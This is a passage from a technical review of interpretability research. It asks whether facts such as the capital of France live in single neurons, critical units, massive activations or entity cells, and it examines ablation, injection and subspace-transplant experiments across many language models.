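The share of neurons kept fell with size in all four families. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number kept rose steeply. Each side of the dispute can cite one of these trends. The figure of 7.8 percent also leaves out a shared expert that runs on every token. When inneratom-ai included this expert and applied the rule Tigges and colleagues used, the model they had tested kept about 18 percent of its active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced that to 12 percent for the same rise in loss.

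These figures count all the neurons a model needs to predict a token, which include more than the neurons behind a fact. To predict the token after "The capital of France is", a model has to handle grammar, style and the general topic as well as the link to Paris. Suppose a large model has to keep 100,000 neurons for this prompt and 100,000 for "The capital of Japan is". If 99,999 of them are the same and have the same activations on both prompts, only one neuron can help distinguish Paris from Tokyo. A smaller model might keep 10,000 neurons for each prompt but have 4,000 that differ. The large model's facts could then be concentrated in far fewer neurons, even though it uses ten times as many per token.

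The rise from 14,000 to 286,000 neurons in Gemma 3 is therefore compatible with facts becoming either more or less concentrated as models grow. A fact can also involve more neurons than any one token does if the model uses different neurons when the question is asked in another format or language.

A small rise in average loss doesn't even show that the neurons a model keeps are enough for its facts. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the average loss is 2, a rise of 2.9 percent is 0.058 per token. Suppose one token in 100 depends on a specific fact and only those tokens get worse. The loss on each would rise by 5.8, dividing the probability of the right answer by about 330, so the model could lose most of its facts and stay within the limit. To count neurons per fact, the researcher would have to keep different numbers of neurons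 and ask the model the 40 questions about France each time, with questions about Japan as a control.

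## Components whose removal breaks everything

Removing certain components leaves a language model unable to write a sensible sentence. Researchers could easily mistake these components for a central store of knowledge, because a model without them gets every factual question wrong.

### A few critical units

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for such components in 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Their search has two stages:

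1. They add random noise to the input tokens' vectors 100 times and rank the model's units by how much each activation changes on average.
2. They set the highest-ranked unit to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and stop when perplexity is at least ten times its normal value.

They call these units neurons, but use the word for numbers in the outputs of many of a model's weight matrices. Most of the critical ones are in the output of the down-projection, the matrix that contains an MLP block's writing vectors. Each of these appears to be one coordinate of the vector the block adds to the residual stream, so thousands of hidden neurons can contribute to that coordinate.

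Zeroing three units was enough to break six of the models. In the largest, Qwen2.5-72B, perplexity rose from 10 to about 22,000, and in Gemma-7B it rose from 10 to 6 × 10²¹. The effect was much weaker in Qwen2.5-32B, where zeroing 45 units raised perplexity from 7 to 101.

One of their examples seems to bear directly on the France claim, but the damage was not limited to France. With three critical units set to zero, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B answered both "What is 2 + 2?" and a question about the capital of France with a string of backslashes. On the France question, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one unit set to zero, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with all three. The last figure is lower than the 0.000008 that "Paris" would get if all of the model's roughly 128,000 tokens were equally likely.

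The three units are therefore necessary for facts about France but not at all specific to them. Of the six rival accounts, only general support predicts that removing them will make the model lose grammar and arithmetic along with the capital of France. The search also supports this account, because it selected the same three units from each of 16 texts in five languages, on subjects such as polar bears and Wall Street, where a store of facts about France should not stand out.

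Three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters also scored zero on seven benchmarks after losing their critical units. These scores are weak evidence that the units held knowledge. MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks, has up to ten options per question, so a model that had lost all its knowledge but could still write answers would get about 10 percent right by guessing. Qin and colleagues accepted only answers in a fixed format, and a score of zero suggests that the models could no longer produce that format.

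They also zeroed every combination of the four critical units in two small models. The table shows the resulting perplexity.

| Units set to zero | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Any one of the four units is enough to prevent the collapse, which is how redundant copies behave. Qin and colleagues suggest that the units form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others, but such a circuit should fail when it loses one member.

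### The same collapse in models that process images

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ranked units in LLaVA-1.5-7B while it described photographs of ten kinds of object. For all ten kinds, zeroing the same four down-projection outputs multiplied perplexity by between 3,600 and 8,200. As a control, they repeatedly zeroed four random units, with negligible effect, which shows that the damage depends on which four units are zeroed. But the control is weak, because a random unit will rarely be as active as the four they chose.

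By contrast, Lu and colleagues had to zero at least 17 percent of the units in LLaVA's vision encoder, which processes images, before the model's descriptions stopped matching the pictures. Perplexity rose no more than about fourfold.

A second model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after between 1,000 and 14,400 down-projection outputs were zeroed. Lu and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but they ranked this model's units differently, by multiplying activation by gradient. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that normalization weakens gradients in proportion to the size of the vector. A ranking that uses gradients could therefore miss a unit because its activation is huge.

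### One weight out of billions

Another reason to doubt that InstructBLIP is so robust is that its language model descends from Llama-7B, a model that breaks when a single weight is set to zero. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that zeroing this weight raised perplexity from 5.7 to 1,211 and lowered average accuracy on seven tasks from 70 to 35 percent. Removing 7,000 of the other largest weights, a stricter control than removing random ones, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most models they examined had at most three of these "super weights", always in a down-projection. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a similarly small set of critical experts.

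Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, reproduced the collapse in five models. Removing weights chosen by size alone had no effect in five other models. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 texts tested.

Their result for OLMo-7B is the most informative about knowledge. Zeroing its super weights multiplied perplexity by 4,400, but accuracy on school science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. The researchers took whichever of four given answers had the lowest perplexity as the model's choice, so the model didn't have to write anything. Much of its knowledge survived the loss of these weights, since it kept about three quarters of its above-chance accuracy.

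Subramanian and colleagues also trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B on the science questions, which reduced accuracy to chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down-projections instead raised accuracy from 60.7 to 64.2 percent. We would expect such widespread damage from changing a component that provides general support, although this experiment differs from the edit from Paris to Lyon.

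### Huge activations and attention sinks

When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B, one enormous number in the residual stream shrank by 75 percent. Sun, Chen and colleagues had named such numbers massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). In Llama 2 7B, they found at most four massive activations among the roughly 40,000 numbers in the residual stream for a short text. The largest was about 2,000, while the median number was about 0.2. All the massive activations were at coordinate 1415 or 2533, and at either the first token or the first full stop or line break. The super weight that Yu and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B writes to coordinate 2533.

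Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the most detailed account of what happens next:

1. One or two early blocks, usually MLP blocks, add huge values to a few coordinates at the first token.
2. The values stay in the residual stream, because the middle layers add very little to those coordinates.
3. Before each block, normalization rescales the vector to a standard length. The huge values dominate it, so the result is nearly the same whatever the first token was.
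4. Many attention heads direct most of their attention to this constant vector, which makes it an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy needs somewhere harmless to put them.
5. One or more late blocks add roughly opposite values, which cancel the huge ones.

In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear in the second layer and vanish in the 31st. LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model derives from Llama 2 7B, and two of its four critical units are in the second layer and two in the 31st. These four units are very probably the two coordinates with massive activations, each counted once in the layer that creates the activations and once in the layer that cancels them.

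Normalization also helps explain a strange result from Qin and colleagues, who multiplied the critical units' activations by various factors and measured perplexity.

| Multiplier | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

Removing these activations does far more harm than reversing them, the opposite of what we would expect if they supported the right answers directly. Suppose a vector has 4,096 numbers, one of them 2,000 and the rest about 0.5. Normalization divides the vector by its length, about 2,000, and multiplies it by √4096 = 64. The huge number becomes 64 and the others 0.016. If the huge number is halved to 1,000, it still becomes 64, and the others become 0.032. Setting it to zero cuts the vector's length to 32, so the others become 1, more than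 60 times their usual size, and the next block receives a very different input. Reversing the huge number leaves the length unchanged, so the others stay at 0.016. This calculation doesn't explain why the damage is already severe at 0.3.

The mechanism is unlikely to hold facts about France. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so in "The capital of France is" nothing at the first token can depend on the word "France". Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that, in seven models, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary triggers massive activations when placed first.

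### Putting a constant in place of the activation

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the massive activations in Llama 2 7B store information or act as constants. They set the activations either to zero or to their averages over 100 texts. Zeroing them reduced accuracy on five tasks from 68.95 to 37 percent, while using the averages left it at 68.94 percent. Accuracy on these tasks therefore depended on the activations being huge, but not on their varying with the text.

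*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to many more models. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of them.

| Model | Normal | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
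| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

In some models, such as the last two, even zeroing does little harm, and Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models will collapse. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Removing one coordinate made LLaDA-8B produce repetitive loops, while removing the largest one from Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy only slightly.

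A model could lose a few facts with little change in its average perplexity. To rule that out, a researcher would have to ask it the 40 questions about France with the constants in place.

### Are the critical units outliers?

Qin and colleagues argue that their units are not just "scale outliers". The collapse is the same at 16-, 32- and 64-bit precision, produces no infinite or undefined values, and isn't prevented by removing normalization from one layer at a time. These checks make it very unlikely that rounding error causes the collapse, but they don't rule out unusually large activations, since a model can depend on a huge constant at any precision.

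They also report that zeroing the units left the normalization values exactly unchanged in every layer, which is hard to reconcile with the destroyed output. Perhaps they measured something that zeroing a unit can't affect, such as the learned scaling weights. They leave a possible link to attention sinks for future work.

The link to massive activations looks likely. Gemma-7B had the most extreme collapse both in their study and in the one by Owen and colleagues, and the position of LLaVA's critical units also fits this explanation. But massive activations don't explain all of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B and restored only the massive activation, they recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy. The super weight affects the same coordinate at every token, and removing it makes common words such as "the" more likely. After "Summer is hot. Winter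 is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81 percent, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9 percent.

### Disagreement about what the huge values do

Sun, Chen and colleagues think that massive activations act as biases, fixed amounts that the model adds regardless of the text. When they added explicit biases to attention during training, massive activations did not develop, but Owen and colleagues found that explicit biases don't prevent them in every model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (October 2026) also describes massive activations as biases. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they control the scale of all other values through normalization. According to *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026), their main role is in training, where they limit the large gradients that attention sinks cause at the first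 token.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether models need massive activations. Adding a normalization step reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while perplexity improved from 10.1 to 9.8 and the attention sinks remained. A trained model can therefore depend completely on values that it could have learned to do without. None of these accounts involves storing facts.

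*Supernodes and Halos* (Cherilyn and Safaai, 2026) describes essential components that vary with the subject matter, so they don't fit the pattern of a constant. Cherilyn and Safaai estimated how much the loss of Llama 3.1 8B would rise without each MLP neuron and selected the top 1 percent in every layer, about 4,600 neurons in total. Removing half of all MLP neurons, including these, raised perplexity from 6.2 to more than 800,000. Removing other neurons and keeping these did far less damage. The selected neurons were mostly not the most active ones, and selections based on two different sources, such as code and scientific papers, typically had only about 6 percent of their combined members in common. However, these results are for thousands of neurons rather than a single node, and for broad kinds of text rather than countries.

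### Three deciding tests

Three tests can distinguish a component that supports everything from one that holds facts about France.

| Test | Expected under general support | Massive activations | Critical units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation with a constant | The model recovers | Run: it recovers | Not reported |
| Compare the activation on different facts | Nearly the same value | Run on different texts, not facts: nearly the same | Not reported |
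| Transplant the activation from a prompt about Japan | The answer stays "Paris" | Not reported | Not reported |

The best evidence for the second test is that the largest activation in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. That variation is large compared with ordinary activations, but normalization removes most of it. The transplant would be uninformative at the first token, because two prompts that both start with "The capital of" have identical activations there. It would have to cover the later positions, where the units could in principle carry information about the country.

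A researcher could record the average activations of the three units in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, separately for the first token and the rest because the two can differ greatly in size. The researcher could then fix the units at those averages and ask the model about France and Japan. If the model again answered every question correctly, the units would be providing general support. If it wrote fluently but still got only France wrong, the variation in the units' activations would matter for France, and the transplant from Japan could show whether that variation identifies the country.

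## Activating a single neuron to bring back knowledge

If a component holds facts about a subject, or gives access to them, activating it should make the model give the right answers to a prompt that never names the subject. Yona and colleagues tested this with single neurons. They call a neuron that responds to one person, place or thing an entity cell, by analogy with the grandmother cell.

### Searching for one neuron per entity

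The 200 entities came from PopQA, a question set built from the Wikidata database. They are 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 other things, mostly titles of films and series. The list includes Paris, Spain and Japan, but not France. The experiments covered seven models from five families, and the results were by far the clearest in Qwen2.5-7B.

For each entity, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They converted each activation to z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeded the neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts. They then ranked all the neurons by a stability score:

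S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The score rewards neurons that respond strongly to the entity and respond equally strongly whatever the prompt asks about it. Here are three invented neurons:

| Neuron | z on first prompt | z on second prompt | Mean | Standard deviation | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| C | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

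A scores higher than B because it is steadier. But C scores the same as A, even though it barely responds to Obama, because its two values happen to be close. Yona and colleagues ran this risk because they used only two prompts per entity. If the two values for each of the 530,432 neurons were independent random draws from a normal distribution, about 3,000 neurons would score above 100.

The top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 198 of the 200 entities. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary English words. Yona and colleagues point out that they ranked neurons from all 28 layers, so the search wasn't limited to early ones. The score may still favour early layers. Attention has mixed little information from words like "origin" and "role" into the name's vector by that stage, so activations should vary less between prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because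 the top neurons in the four models from other families were generally deeper and more spread out.

The search often ranks the same neuron first for different forms of a name, which is the best evidence that it finds more than coincidences. In Qwen2.5-7B, this happened for "FBI" and the agency's full name, for most misspellings of Barack Obama, and for Paris written in several scripts.

### Reversing the neuron

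Yona and colleagues then multiplied the neuron's activation by factors from 1 down to −3 at every token and measured how well the model recalled facts about the entity. On their scale, 1 is normal recall, and the baseline is recall when unfamiliar names replace the entity's name. Multiplying the activation of Obama's neuron in layer 2 by −3 lowered recall about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump fell to 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed an automated version of this test, which also checked that the model still worked. The pass rate was 68 percent for places and 54 percent for people.

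They describe this as evidence of necessity, but reversing a neuron's activation can block recall even if the model doesn't need that neuron. Suppose two neurons each add 3 units of a signal that identifies Obama, and recall needs only 3 units. Setting one neuron to zero leaves 3, so recall still works. Multiplying its activation by −3 instead leaves 3 − 9 = −6, so recall fails. Recall may therefore need far fewer than 131 neurons.

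*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) shows that a top-ranked neuron may not be unique. It examines neurons that an earlier method selected because they predict when a model will make things up. Suppressing these neurons changed accuracy more than suppressing random ones did, but the method had picked them from larger groups of correlated neurons. Obama's neuron could likewise be one of several that do much the same thing.

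Trump is also an easy control. If the neuron represented American presidents in general, reversing it would have harmed recall about both Obama and Trump, so the result rules out that explanation. It does not rule out a neuron for the Obama family, so questions about Michelle Obama would be a harder test.

### Activating the neuron without the name

The test of sufficiency, which Yona and colleagues call injection, has four steps:

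1. Replace the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?"
2. At the position of X, set the activations in the neuron's layer to their averages over many entities.
3. Set the chosen neuron's activation to m + α(v − m), where m is its average over entities, v is its usual value for Obama, and α is the strength of the injection.
4. Check whether the first token of a correct answer is among the model's top five predictions.

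If m is 0.5 and v is 4.5, a strength of 1 sets the neuron to its usual value for Obama, and a strength of 200 sets it to 800.5.

The researchers ran this test only for the 131 entities whose neurons had passed the reversal test. With the real name in place, the model correctly answered 109 of the 262 questions about these entities by the top-five standard. The table shows how many of those 109 answers came back when X replaced the name.

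| Intervention at X | Answers recovered |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 2 (1.8 percent) |
| Average entity plus another entity's neuron | 2 (1.8 percent) |
| Average entity plus the entity's own neuron | 69 (63.3 percent) |

The 109 questions concerned 79 entities. Activating one neuron was enough for 41 of them, and activating the top five raised the count only to 42.

The gap between 63.3 and 1.8 percent is large, and the second control shows that strongly activating an arbitrary entity cell doesn't produce it. Several features of the design still limit what we can conclude from the result.

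The first is how the researchers selected the cases. Leaving out questions the model can't answer is reasonable, since there is no knowledge to bring back. But the reversal test had already removed 69 neurons with weak or messy effects, so 63.3 percent is the success rate for the most promising neurons. The 41 entities with a successful single neuron are about a fifth of the original 200.

The researchers also tried nine strengths from 1 to 200 and kept the best one for each entity. Luck can't explain most of the effect, because nine independent attempts with a 1.8 percent chance each would produce at least one success only about 15 percent of the time. The larger problem is that high strengths give the neuron activations far beyond any it has on real text. A success at strength 64 shows what the neuron can make the model do, but a success at strength 1 would be much better evidence of what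 the neuron normally does.

Even a strength of 1 creates an unusual state, because it combines Obama's value for one neuron with average values for the others. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that such combinations leave the natural range for almost any shape that range could have. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre.

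Starting from an average entity limits the claim in another way. The average presumably gives later layers the information that X is the name of something, and perhaps that it is well known, so the neuron only has to specify which entity it is. Yona and colleagues say they are testing movement from the average towards a particular entity, not whether one neuron can build an entity from nothing. A run that left the other activations at X unchanged would show how much the average contributes.

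Finally, one correct token among five predictions is weak evidence of recall. Madrid's neuron might make "Spain" more likely after any question, which would count as recall when the question is which country Madrid is in. A researcher could test for this by activating Barcelona's neuron instead. Activating either neuron should produce "Spain" as the country, but only Madrid's should produce "yes" to the question of whether X is the capital.

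### Results in other models

The injection results are much weaker outside the Qwen family. The next table uses a different standard. The answer needed at least 30 percent of its normal probability and a clear lead over the controls. The researchers activated up to five neurons per entity.

| Model | Passed the reversal test, of 200 | Also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
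| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo-7B, reversing a neuron also harmed recall about the control entity, so the 23 successes in that model are less specific to the target entity than they look. In Qwen3-8B, the comparison of Obama and Trump was noisy, so Yona and colleagues present London and Paris instead, which separated more cleanly. Because they chose this pair for its cleaner separation, it can't show how common such a separation is.

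The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the reversal test. This shows that ordinary further training leaves the neurons in place, but the result is not an independent replication because the two models share most of their training.

Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data might explain why Qwen2.5-7B stands out. Another possible explanation is that other models use groups of neurons to identify entities, which a search for the single most stable neuron would miss. In either case, five successes out of 200 in Llama 3.1 8B give little reason to expect a France neuron there.

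### Does the neuron store facts or an identity?

A neuron behaves like an access point when it responds to one entity under many spellings and activating it makes several facts about that entity available. Yona and colleagues also call their entity cells access points. The results support the existence of such local access points in Qwen2.5-7B, but they are evidence against a single node for all knowledge, because nearly every entity has its own neuron and reversing Obama's leaves facts about Trump intact.

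Spain and Madrid have different neurons, as do Japan and Tokyo, which makes it less likely that one neuron covers everything about a country. If France had a neuron of this kind, a question about the capital of France might depend on it, while a question about which country Paris is in would depend on the neuron for Paris.

These neurons may respond to names rather than entities. The same neuron ranks first for Japan and the Empire of Japan. Another ranks first for both the city of Troy and Helen of Troy, though it passed the reversal test only for the city. "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam" have different neurons although they refer to the same person. These results would make sense if the neurons responded mainly to the last word of a name. The results for the FBI and for Paris in several scripts are evidence against this, since those forms have different last tokens. Testing names with two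 meanings would help settle the question. If a neuron for the country of Jordan responds to the entity, it should stay inactive when the text is about Michael Jordan.

Even a neuron that identifies an entity may contain none of the facts about it. It always adds the same writing vector, scaled up or down. That vector could in principle contain Obama's spouse, birthplace and party all at once, or it could be a label that later layers use to look those facts up, and injection works in both cases.

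*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* uses two methods that could help to tell them apart. Locking copies the residual stream at the entity's position from one layer to all later layers, so further processing there can't add anything. Isolating lets only chosen layers process the entity and gives the layers between them activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel. Across 2,000 prompts per model, the earliest layer at which the answer survived locking averaged 4.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B. Most facts needed several layers of processing before they were available. This favours the label, although Yona and colleagues found their clearest neurons in a different model.

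A researcher could test Obama's neuron directly by activating it at X and holding the residual stream at that position fixed after the neuron's layer. If the model can no longer name his spouse or birthplace, later layers at that position must supply something the neuron doesn't. If it still can, the result is ambiguous, because attention could copy the label to the last position, where the model could look up the facts. The researcher would then have to look for later components that each carry a single fact, such as the name of Obama's spouse.

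However, it may be too simple to say that the model first identifies the entity and then looks up its facts. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs* also reports an attempt to read the entity's full name from the intermediate states, which succeeded at some point along only 12.9 percent of the main routes in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.1 percent in Qwen3 8B. Either the decoding method misses many identities, or models often retrieve a fact without first forming a separate representation of the entity.

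Some neurons that influence factual answers are not even access points. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) used the method of Dai and colleagues to look for knowledge neurons in the last MLP block of GPT-2 small. Eight neurons each appeared among the top 20 for at least 16 of 20 prompts, so they can't be specific to one fact. Setting each prompt's top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh concludes that these neurons help route information from attention. By contrast, an entity cell that passes both of Yona and colleagues' tests is at least specific to its entity and makes the right answers more likely.

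### Right answers through an unused route

An inserted pattern can also produce the right answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen when researchers transplant only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Researchers often find that direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction until the transplant changes the answer as desired.

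Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network of three hidden units that copies its input to its output. The first unit receives the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, but if it were active, twice its value would be added to the output. The third carries the input to the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on an input of 1 and transplants activations from a run on 5, but only along a direction that combines the first two units equally.

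| | Run on 1 | Run on 5 | Run on 1 after the transplant | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Second unit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Third unit | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 5 | 5 | |

Along this direction, the two runs differ only because of the first unit. The transplant spreads that difference equally over both units, which activates the second. The output becomes 5, as it would if the researcher had transplanted the third unit. Yet neither of the first two units affects the output in a normal run.

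They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John sentences. A trained direction in one MLP block reduced the correct name's lead over the other name by 46.7 percent. After they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output, the reduction was only 13.5 percent. Transplanting the whole block's activations increased the lead by 8 percent. They even found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. In GPT-2 XL, similar directions changed the model's factual answers, for instance by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they transplanted the whole MLP activation.

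Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the ignored part of a direction is a bad test. In the small network, even the third unit fails it, although that unit does carry the signal. The output depends on the second and third units in a ratio of 2 to 1, so most of the third unit's direction counts as ignored. Transplanting only the part that isn't ignored changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the full effect. The direction in GPT-2 small changed the predicted name in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In their view, such directions reflect distributed representations and should not be called illusions.

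The objection to the test is sound, but it doesn't explain why one direction in an MLP block moved the answer towards the wrong name when the whole block moved it slightly the other way. Makelov and colleagues also reasonably argue that several components usually contribute to a prediction, so one that removes almost half of the correct name's lead matters even if it changes the top name by itself in only 4.2 percent of cases.

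In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn the comparison with the whole into a general check. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. If the whole moves the answer by 1 and one part moves it by 3, the rest must move it by about −2. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole without representing the concept any better. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they trained a direction in the final residual stream to change the ending of a film review from "great" to "terrible". It moved the answer 2.98 times as far as replacing the whole state did. Most such excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of the whole instead of rewarding larger effects.

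They recommend reporting every such effect beside the effect of the whole state at the same place, but they acknowledge that this comparison measures only the size of the effect. Makelov and colleagues validated another direction in GPT-2 small with several independent experiments, and its effect was also larger than that of the whole state (140.7 percent compared with 123.6 percent).

It is hard to say how often real experiments use an abnormal route, because researchers don't usually know the right one. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden routes in four models, including Qwen2.5-7B. The routes stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. In the task of choosing between "he" and "she", when the planted routes drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes depended mostly on those routes.

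Results in unmodified models were more reassuring. Liu and Chen kept later neurons within their ranges on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. By this measure, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was a restricted form of DAS that had to avoid the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of its successes on subject-verb agreement seemed to rely on out-of-range neurons. However, the method caught at most 2.6 percent of planted cases in which every neuron stayed in its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

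The Obama neuron avoids one version of this problem, because Yona and colleagues didn't train a direction to produce the answers and the neuron's activation does vary between entities. But other neurons in the same layer might normally cancel what it adds, and injecting it at a strength of 64 could activate later neurons that are inactive on real text about Obama. A researcher could check for cancellation by transplanting the whole layer's MLP activations from a prompt about Obama into the position of X. If that recovered far fewer answers than the single neuron, it would mean the other neurons normally counteract it. Repeating the injection while keeping later neurons within their natural ranges would reveal at least the more obvious cases where the answers depend on abnormal activations.

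Liu and Chen point out that an unusual route may be acceptable if the claim is only that a component can control the answer. The claim about France is stronger. If activating a neuron made the model answer "euro" through a route it never otherwise uses, the experiment would show that the neuron can control the answer, but not where the model normally gets that fact.

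## Checking whether one store serves every question format and language

A neuron could pass every test described so far on open-ended questions in English and still have no effect on answers to multiple-choice questions or questions in Chinese. Showing that it is a hub therefore also requires testing it across question formats and languages.

Elhelo and colleagues have run the most thorough test of question formats. They first looked at when a model learns each fact, then at which components trained models use to answer.

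### When a fact appears in each format

If one store served every format, a model that had learned the capital of France for open questions should be able to use it in any other format it could handle. Elhelo and colleagues checked this on 105 saved versions, or checkpoints, of OLMo-3-7B, from early training to the finished model. They used 230 facts, such as capitals, official languages and the cities where companies have their headquarters. Each fact came in the six formats described earlier, which makes 1,380 pairs of a fact and a format. They applied three rules:

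1. A fact emerges in a format at the first checkpoint where the model gives the right answer an average probability above 0.6, after a correction for guessing.
2. A format emerges at the first checkpoint where at least a quarter of the facts have passed that threshold.
3. A fact should emerge in a format no later than the point at which the format has emerged and the fact has emerged in some other format.

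The model learned to answer multiple-choice questions after about 99,000 training steps. Suppose it first named the capital of France correctly on open questions at step 85,000. If both formats use one shared store, the model should also answer the multiple-choice version correctly by step 99,000. If it did so only at step 300,000, the pair would count as a failure.

Correct answers in two formats are only weak evidence for a single store, because a model with separate stores could learn a fact in both formats at about the same time from different training texts. A single store is harder to reconcile with a model that has the fact and can handle a format but can't give the fact in that format.

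The analysis excluded 174 pairs because the fact first emerged in the tested format, so there was no earlier source. It also excluded 175 failures in which, by the deadline, the model had lost either the fact in the other formats or its skill in the tested format. Of the remaining 1,031 pairs, 47.9 percent were failures. Counting the 175 would have raised the rate to 55 percent, so excluding them favours the idea of a shared store. In a 32-billion-parameter model, 50.3 percent were failures at a threshold of 0.6, and 33.5 percent at a threshold of 0.8.

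A single store could still produce many of these failures. A format counts as emerged once a quarter of the facts have passed, so up to three quarters may still be missing at that checkpoint. Any of those facts that had already passed in another format miss the deadline. If the model's skill at multiple choice improved gradually, the best-learned facts would pass first and the rest later, even with one store.

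The order in which formats emerge points to a similar problem. Facts that had emerged in a format where the model must produce the answer appeared on time in other formats in 40 to 90 percent of cases. For facts that had emerged in one of the two multiple-choice formats, the rate was only 3 to 42 percent. Both ranges exclude cases where the second format was true-or-false statements, because that format emerged very late. Picking Paris out of four cities takes less knowledge than naming it, so one weak trace of the fact might be enough for the first task but not for the second.

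### Testing whether the effect of format depends on the fact

A fairer test allows for some facts being stronger and some formats being harder than others. If the model has a single store, these two differences should add up. The table shows invented log-probabilities of the right answer, where values closer to zero are better.

| Fact | Open question | Multiple choice, effects add up | Multiple choice, effects interact |
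|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Capital of Japan | −3 | −4 | −2 |

In the third column, switching to multiple choice lowers the value for each fact by one point. In the last column, it lowers France's value by one point and raises Japan's by one point. France's strength and the difficulty of multiple choice can't explain that, because the effect of the format depends on the fact, which statisticians call an interaction. The interaction accounts for half of the variation among that column's four numbers, and the overall difference between the two facts accounts for the other half.

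Elhelo and colleagues fitted the same model to their data, with ten phrasings for each fact and format:

y = μ + α(fact) + β(format) + γ(fact, format) + ε

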